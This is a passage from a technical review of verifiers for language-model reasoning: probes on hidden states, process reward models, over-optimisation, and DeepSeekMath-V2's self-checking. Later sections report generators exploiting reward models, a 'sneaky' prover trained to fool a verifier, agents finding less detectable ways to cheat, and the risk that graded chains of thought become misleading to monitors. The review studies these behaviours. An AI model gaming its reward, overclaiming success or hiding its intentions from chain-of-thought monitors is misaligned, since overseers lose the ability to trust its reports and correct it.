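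Trained verifiers may also be less prone to favouring their own errors. A model prompted to check its own work has no outside information about which of its convincing solutions are wrong. A verifier trained on the generator's labelled solutions learns from those errors, even if it started from the same weights. It is not yet known whether this training removes the effect.

Researchers could train two verifiers of the same size on the same labelled solutions, one built from the generator's base model and the other from a different developer's model. They could then test both on new solutions from that generator. Prompting the same two models to check solutions without this training would show how much the training helped each one. The comparison could also include a generator trained to check its own work. None of the studies covered here made all of these comparisons.

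## Small probes that read the generator's internal states

A probe is the least independent kind of trained verifier, because its only input is the activations the generator computed while writing the solution. Like a small process reward model (PRM), it learns from labelled solutions. But, as in self-checking, its input depends on the generator's interpretation of the problem. If that interpretation is wrong, the probe has no other to compare it with and can only detect activation patterns that tend to accompany mistakes.

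### How ReProbe scores a step

ReProbe, the method of Ni and colleagues, scores a step such as Tim's third, "The bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8", as follows:

1. While the generator writes the step, the system saves a set of numbers for each token. One version of the probe uses the hidden states from every layer. The other uses the attention that each token pays to the five tokens before it, along with the scores of the likeliest next tokens.
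2. A linear layer compresses each token's numbers, and a one-layer transformer relates the tokens of the step to one another.
3. The probe averages the results over all the tokens in the step.
4. A two-layer network turns the average into a probability that the step is correct.

The probe processes each step separately, but the generator's states already depend on the problem and the earlier steps, so the probe doesn't have to interpret the text from scratch. This is probably why fewer than 10 million parameters are enough.

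Ni and colleagues trained their probes on about 32,000 solutions, three sampled for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator labelled the steps. Training took about 4 GPU-hours for the hidden-state version and 32 for the attention version. The paper twice gives the labelling cost as about $200, but gives it as more than $2,000 in the limitations section.

### Detecting wrong steps

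Ni and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of wrong steps that a checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Flagging more steps raises recall but usually lowers precision. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong, which was about 6% on GSM8K and 59% on a meeting-planning test. The table shows results for solutions by Qwen3-8B.

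| Checker | Mathematics (3 tests) | Planning and question answering (5 tests) | All 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Generator's probability that the step is true | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe on attention, generator's labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Probe on hidden states, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
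| Probe on hidden states, generator's labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The best 7B PRM narrowly led on mathematics, but the best probe had a clear lead on the other subjects. Both were trained only on mathematics, and Ni and colleagues think the PRMs overfit to it. Another possible reason is that this PRM started from a model specialised in mathematics, while the probe reads the internal states of a newer, general-purpose 8B model.

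The probe did not keep its overall lead with every generator. It scored higher than the best PRM for Qwen3-1.7B (0.447 to 0.427), but lower for Phi-4 (0.448 to 0.474) and Qwen3-32B (0.585 to 0.613). In each case, the probe still did slightly better outside mathematics.

The transformer inside the probe also matters. A linear layer that judged each token separately scored 0.124 lower than the step-level probe trained on the same labels. The most useful information often comes at the end of a step. When Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with an average, the last token had the largest effect on the score in about 40% of steps. *HSRM* (2026), a hidden-state verifier for best-of-N, reads only the states at step boundaries, which shortens its input and needs no further pass through the generator.

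### Choosing and guiding solutions

Better detection led to only modest gains in choosing solutions. The next table gives the average accuracy of the best probe and the best PRM in each experiment.

| Experiment | Single answer | Best PRM | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Qwen3-8B (8 tests) | 59.8% | 61.5% | 62.8% |
| Beam search, Qwen3-8B (7 tests) | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| Best-of-10, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning (5 tests) | 52.8% | 63.0% | 60.6% |

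In the first experiment, picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given about 76%, so the best probe gained 3 of the 16 available percentage points. A different probe had detected errors best. On GSM8K, a majority vote scored 97.6%, the best probes 97.8%, and both hidden-state probes only 96.1%.

The probes' lead over PRMs looks larger in beam search, partly because some PRMs made the generator worse. The generator solved 95.6% of the GSM8K problems with a single answer, but only 80.4% when the PRM trained on PRM800K guided the search. On MATH, no search guided by a probe or a PRM matched the 92.4% of a single answer. The single-answer figures come from the best-of-N experiment, so small differences may mean little.

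For long reasoning, Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. The probe reached 60.6%, almost 8 points better than a single answer. Choosing the solution to which the generator had given the highest probability did equally well and needs no training. Ni and colleagues present this experiment as further support for the probe, although the best PRM did better. The probe was trained on excerpts of at most 1,024 tokens, so it may not be well suited to full-length reasoning.

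A probe's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. Scoring 500 MATH solutions took 14 seconds with the best probe and 34 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, not counting generation. The speedup is smaller than the difference in parameters suggests, presumably because extracting the features also takes time. Ni and colleagues also used the probe as a filter, sending only the steps it flagged as likely errors to a PRM. This avoided 56% of the PRM's checks on MATH without lowering the detection score.

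### Outside help in the labels

Ni and colleagues call the probe self-supervised when the generator labels its own steps. But the labelling model was always given the reference answer, even when it was the generator, so the labels contain outside information that the generator would not have when checking a new solution. A generator given the answer $34 can work backwards to the mistake in Tim's third step, and the probe then learns which activations accompanied that mistake.

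The test labels also came from a model, DeepSeek-R1, which judged the steps with access to the reference answer. It agreed with human annotators on 95% of the steps in PRM800K but only 87% of those in undergraduate proofs. About 18% of the proof steps were labelled as incorrect, so a 13% error rate in the labels makes the scores on that test unreliable. Testing against DeepSeek-R1's labels might also inflate the scores of probes trained on its labels, but this can't explain the main result, because the hidden-state probe trained on the generator's labels scored higher.

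A probe also works with only one generator, so a developer who changes the generator has to train a new probe. Someone who can access a model only through a service that returns text can't use a probe.

### Stopping once the answer is right

A probe can check each intermediate answer while the generator is still reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, the generator is stopped once the probe's confidence in an answer passes a threshold. With an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a threshold of 0.85 cut the number of tokens on MATH by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate for the same saving.

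This use depends on calibration, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. A probe trained and tested on MATH had an average calibration error of 0.03, but one trained on GSM8K had an error of 0.25 on AIME competition problems, so the same threshold could stop the model on many wrong answers. Probes trained on mathematics also ranked answers poorly on logic puzzles.

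The signal was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no training in long reasoning. This suggests that such training strengthens it. But the savings show that the distilled model often keeps reasoning after its activations indicate a right answer.

### Internal signals and stated verdicts

On Qwen3-8B's solutions, the best probe scored 0.604, while the probability the generator itself assigned to a step being true scored 0.302, barely above chance. This suggests that models hold information about their errors that their stated verdicts don't reflect. Several studies tested this more directly, mostly using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

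*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. A linear probe trained on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 100 MATH problems and tested on 200 others reached 0.953, compared with 0.721 for the model's probability that its answer was true and 0.674 for its stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The probe was less accurate for other models, reaching 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that linear probes beat stated confidence in three subject areas, by 0.09 to 0.15 in factual recall and logical reasoning.

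However, a single probability or rating is a weak form of self-checking. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, then tried to predict which of its verdicts were right. The model's probability that its verdict was true scored 0.329, worse than guessing, while agreement on the verdict among ten sampled written critiques scored 0.680. The critiques therefore contained useful information that the single probability did not capture. Neither Ni and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues compared their probes with a long written review by the generator, the kind of self-checking that worked for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

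The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled solutions, while the stated verdicts came from prompts alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from training rather than from access to internal states. Khalifa and colleagues showed that training can help a lot, using 1,000 examples to turn models that barely functioned as judges into good ones.

### Difficulty in place of errors

A probe can also score well by recognising hard problems. Suppose a generator gets 90% of its solutions right on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives every solution to the same problem the same score, so it can't help choose among them in best-of-N selection.

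Yuan and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. When their probe chose among 12 solutions by the 3B model, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for a majority vote and 88% for picking a correct solution whenever there was one. With the 7B model, the probe did no better than a random choice. The probe usually rated wrong solutions as more likely to be wrong than right solutions to the same problem, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. For a distilled reasoning model, it rated the right solutions as more likely to be wrong, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

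They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", because changing the activations didn't repair the reasoning either. Shifting them away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and blending in states from a correct solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy, in the worst case to zero. The drop from blending is weak evidence about the signal, since mixing states from two different texts could disrupt any computation. A lack of causal effect also wouldn't explain the failure in best-of-N, because choosing a finished solution only requires the signal to rank solutions to the same problem correctly.

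### Signals already visible in the text

Hidden states also represent the text itself, so a probe may be using information that is available from the text alone. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the first reasoning step. It scored 0.590, compared with 0.787 for a probe on the same step.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used a stronger text baseline and found a much smaller gap. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on long solutions to hard mathematics problems. The baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the whole text, such as sentence length, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe scored 0.81 for both,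 but the researchers had decided in advance to require a lead of 0.05 before crediting it with using hidden information.

The two results are compatible. A first step contains few signs of trouble, but a long solution with repeated backtracking has many, and a text classifier can count them. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features still improved the prediction, so the hidden states probably contain some information that the features miss, though not much in this case.

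The probes were also poor at finding where a solution failed. Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to find the step after which the model could hardly ever reach the right answer, which need not be the first wrong step. Since these failures tend to come late, a rule could predict the step using only the length of the solution. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it in one of two versions. A better probe may still be possible, because the labels came from only a few rollouts per step and the stored hidden states were often from slightly too early in the text.

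### Planted errors

A model's internal states can also show that a chain contains an error without showing whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced one result in a chain of calculations with a wrong number and let models of 3 to 8 billion parameters continue. Linear probes distinguished altered chains from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which altered chains would end in a wrong answer. The models stated either very high or very low confidence, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

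In Tim's problem, this would be like planting "$8" for the bundle and finding that the wrong number can be detected from the activations whether or not the model later corrects it. A planted number may also be easier to recognise than one of the model's own mistakes, because the model would have been unlikely to write it.

Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger corrections. When they asked the model to recheck its work, it made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. When they instead sampled several continuations from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe, four wrong answers became correct and no correct answers became wrong. This is promising, but four answers are too few to establish how well the method works.

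### Verdicts that use internal signals

A model's stated verdicts do use some of the information in its activations. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers, so its checks depended on a specific internal signal. CountDown is an easy case because checking an answer mostly means comparing a result with the target, but the researchers found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

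In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Google's Gemma was asked to verify its own answers and accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Internal activations predicted these verdicts better than stated confidence did. Much of the problem is that Gemma is too lenient. If its internal scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a neutral cutoff applied to the same scores would accept about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Even with these lenient verdicts, Gemma raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2% by revising the answers it doubted.

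Training a model to state its internal confidence would be a more direct remedy than attaching a probe. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes poor stated confidence as a failure to report a signal that exists inside the model. It covers an attempt to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to state its confidence more accurately. The planned experiment failed, but the method worked after a change made in response to the results. If such training becomes reliable, self-checking could gain some of the probe's advantage and would also work for users who see only the text.

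## Verifiers used to train the generator

Rewarding a generator during reinforcement learning is a harder test of a verifier than choosing among finished solutions. Training shifts the generator towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including any kind of wrong solution that it scores as correct.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose a generator is correct 40% of the time. Its verifier gives correct solutions a score of 0.9 and ordinary wrong ones 0.2. But one solution in 1,000 is wrong and gets a score of 1.0 because it contains some trick, such as a confident summary in place of the working. Best-of-16 with this verifier is correct about 98% of the time, because the trick seldom appears among 16 samples.

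Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting generator. The ideal result of such training gives each solution *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) · e^(*t* · *r*(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability under the starting generator, *r*(*y*) is the verifier's score, and *t* is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the example, this gives the following results.

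| Pressure towards high scores (*t*) | Average score | Right solutions | Solutions with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% |

Accuracy first rises with the score, then collapses while the score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the score would miss this failure, which is called over-optimisation. Best-of-N can fail in the same way, but it takes far more samples. With 1,000 samples per problem, the trick would appear 63% of the time and be selected whenever it did.

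Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised a generator against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Among the models trained on these labels, larger ones were harder to exploit, which is evidence against using small verifiers to train generators. However, the tasks were general instructions rather than step-by-step mathematics.

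A generator has many ways to find such weaknesses. Pan and colleagues point out that even slight rewording produces text the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can change when only the wording does. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers report that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents found more complex and less detectable ways to cheat.

### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

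DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly with rewards based on checks a program could run, such as whether the final answer matched a known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models (PRMs) among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found steps hard to define in general reasoning. They were also hard to label well, because labels from models were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to scale. The paper also argues that the generator will inevitably exploit a learned PRM, and that retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search.

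These are a developer's conclusions from its own experiments, published without the results. The labelling problems apply to any use of a PRM, but exploitation is mainly a problem in training. A program that compares answers is much harder to fool than a learned model, but it rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning, and it can't grade a proof.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that reduces the work of retraining the verifier. PRIME derives step scores from outcome labels, as Yuan and colleagues had done, and keeps updating the verifier on the generator's newest solutions. Training already produces these solutions and checks their answers, so the updates need no new labels. Cui and colleagues found that a fixed verifier became less accurate as the generator changed, while an updated one stayed accurate. The generator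 also learned faster with PRIME than with outcome rewards alone. PRIME answers the objection about labelling effort, but its verifier still has the limits of outcome labels.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead set out to find the verifier's mistakes. They trained a large generator in two roles on grade-school mathematics. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that fooled it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it.

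Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful role's solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky role's. The helpful role, trained to write for a small verifier, solved fewer problems than a generator trained only for right answers. The approach also needs known answers to determine which accepted solutions are wrong.

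### A trained verifier for proofs

Proofs often have no final answer for a program to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade them and used it to train a generator. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

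The verifier writes an analysis of the proof, lists any problems it finds, and gives a score. In reinforcement learning, a response in the required format earned

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. This reward has a loophole: a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a 0 earns full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist. In Tim's cable problem, it could reject the solution by claiming that $60 − $18 is not $42.

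To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues also had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the problems identified in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis with invented errors received little or no reward. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the training reward, so some of the rise may be over-optimisation. The final verifier learned both to score proofs and to rate analyses.

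### Paying the generator for honest self-assessment

The generator learned to write proofs with the verifier's score as its reward. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. It could still repair the flaws that the verifier pointed out. Shao and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

In their training recipe, the generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it should already be able to find flaws in a proof. If that was also true when they made this observation, the generator's lenient grading of its own proofs probably came more from its reward, which had so far depended only on the proof, than from a lack of skill.

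Shao and colleagues then rewarded the self-assessment as well. For a response in the right format, the reward was

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the written self-assessment. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1, the highest rating.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
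|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, the generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and 0 for claiming that the proof works. Repairing the proof earns far more, so the generator does best by finding and fixing as many flaws as it can before it answers.

However, the formula doesn't reward calibrated confidence. Suppose a proof has a 55% chance of scoring 1 and a 45% chance of scoring 0. If *m* is always 1, the self-assessment part of the reward averages 0.132 for claiming a 1, 0.120 for claiming a 0.5 and 0.108 for claiming a 0. The generator does best by claiming full marks, even though the proof is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

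### Keeping the verifier ahead of the generator

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Experts couldn't label enough of them, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each new proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
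3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or are left out.

Labels based on repeated analyses can be better than any single verdict. If one analysis in five notices a particular error, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only 3% of the time. Confirming a reported error is also easier than finding one. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks.

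If the verifier never detects an error in a proof, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept the error. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that generators and evaluators can adapt to each other in this way while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. The best evidence about DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore comes from human graders.

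### Competition results

Two of the experiments used DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier as the judge. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its proofs improved when it could revise them up to seven times, using its own assessments to decide what to fix and when to stop. The proof it rated highest among 32 final proofs per problem also scored well above the average. But the generator, unlike GPT-5, had been trained to score well with this verifier, so the comparison between models may be unfair.

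For the hardest problems, the final generator wrote the proofs and did all the checking. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs, chose eight analyses of each, preferably ones that reported problems, and wrote one revised proof per chosen analysis. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, one round requires about 33,000 analyses. Human experts graded the best proofs.

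| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant that year. Experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came fairly close to it on the harder half.

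The self-checks agreed well with the graders. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually found real flaws in its own work. However, repeating the checks would not catch a flaw that the model can't detect.

These results are the best evidence so far that a generator can learn to check itself on hard mathematics. Most of what it learned came from a separately trained verifier, which got its skill from expert grades. But that verifier was as large as the generator, and each round of training passed weights from one to the other. The competition scores don't show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed, because better proof-writing and the huge search would have raised them too.

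### Learning to solve by learning to check

Smaller generators can learn to check themselves too. In *S²R* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 3,100 examples of solutions that included checks and corrections, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen both behaviors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. The training rewarded correct solutions as well as good checks, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the checks.

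Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained solving and self-checking separately in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each model earned reward only for solving problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of problems, with labels supplied by a program that compared final answers. The judging version was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and on none from problems where all its attempts had failed.

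Learning to judge solutions made the 1.5-billion-parameter model better at solving problems, but learning to solve problems did not make it better at judging its own solutions. The next table gives average results on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
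| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge did about as well overall as those trained to solve, with much shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues think these models recognise when their reasoning is going wrong and so waste less text on empty checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to solve.

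Another explanation is that judging gives a model practice at solving problems, since verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. Training on verdicts then rewards good problem-solving indirectly. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment with planted mistakes doesn't rule out the second.

The model trained to solve was also not very hard to match. With a majority vote over samples on MATH, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2%, the one trained to solve 54.2%, and the one trained to judge 55.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to solve clearly beat the one trained to judge on two of the six tests, including AIME 2025 (18.1% to 11.7%).

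The claim that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions also looks weaker for the largest model. Chen and colleagues had each version judge solutions written by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

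Training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems improved its judgement of solutions almost as much as training it to judge them did. The solutions it judged came from another model, so its judgement of its own solutions may have changed less. Fan and colleagues found that training a 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems slightly lowered its score at finding errors. The effect probably depends on the model, and three model sizes are too few to show a trend.

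Trained self-checks were also more useful at test time. Adding the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts to a majority vote changed the vote's accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four tests. After the model was trained to judge, the change was between 0 and +3.4 points. These gains are still small, since the 3.4 points on AIME amount to one problem and the 1.2 points on MATH amount to six.

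Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, the best at every size except 3B, where training only to judge was about equal. Mixing both rewards into every step gave lower accuracies of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Alternating takes extra computation, and nobody has yet tested it on much larger models or outside mathematics.

### Rewards on private reasoning

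Developers monitor reasoning models' private chains of thought for signs of cheating and other unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat.

Process rewards on private reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. Suppose a PRM gives a low score to any step that contains "I'll guess here". The generator can raise its score by working the step out, or by guessing without mentioning it. If the PRM can't distinguish the two, it rewards both. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the risk that a model learns to write misleading reasoning when the reward depends on its chain of thought.

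OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines include keeping automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their training tasks.

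Developers have broken this rule by accident. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, graders read the chains of thought. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier Anthropic models before anyone noticed.

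These accidents are limited evidence about process rewards, because a grader that is accidentally given the reasoning while scoring something else puts much less pressure on that reasoning than a PRM that scores every step. Even if the accidents did little damage, that would not show that training with a PRM is safe.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving the verifier only the solution that the generator presents. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward scores only the finished proof and the self-assessment that follows it. In Chen and colleagues' judging experiments, the reward depended only on the final verdict. PRIME, by contrast, assigns rewards throughout the generated text, including any reasoning before the answer. Scoring only the presented solution may still influence the private reasoning, because the same weights produce both. It also loses information about where that reasoning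 first went wrong.
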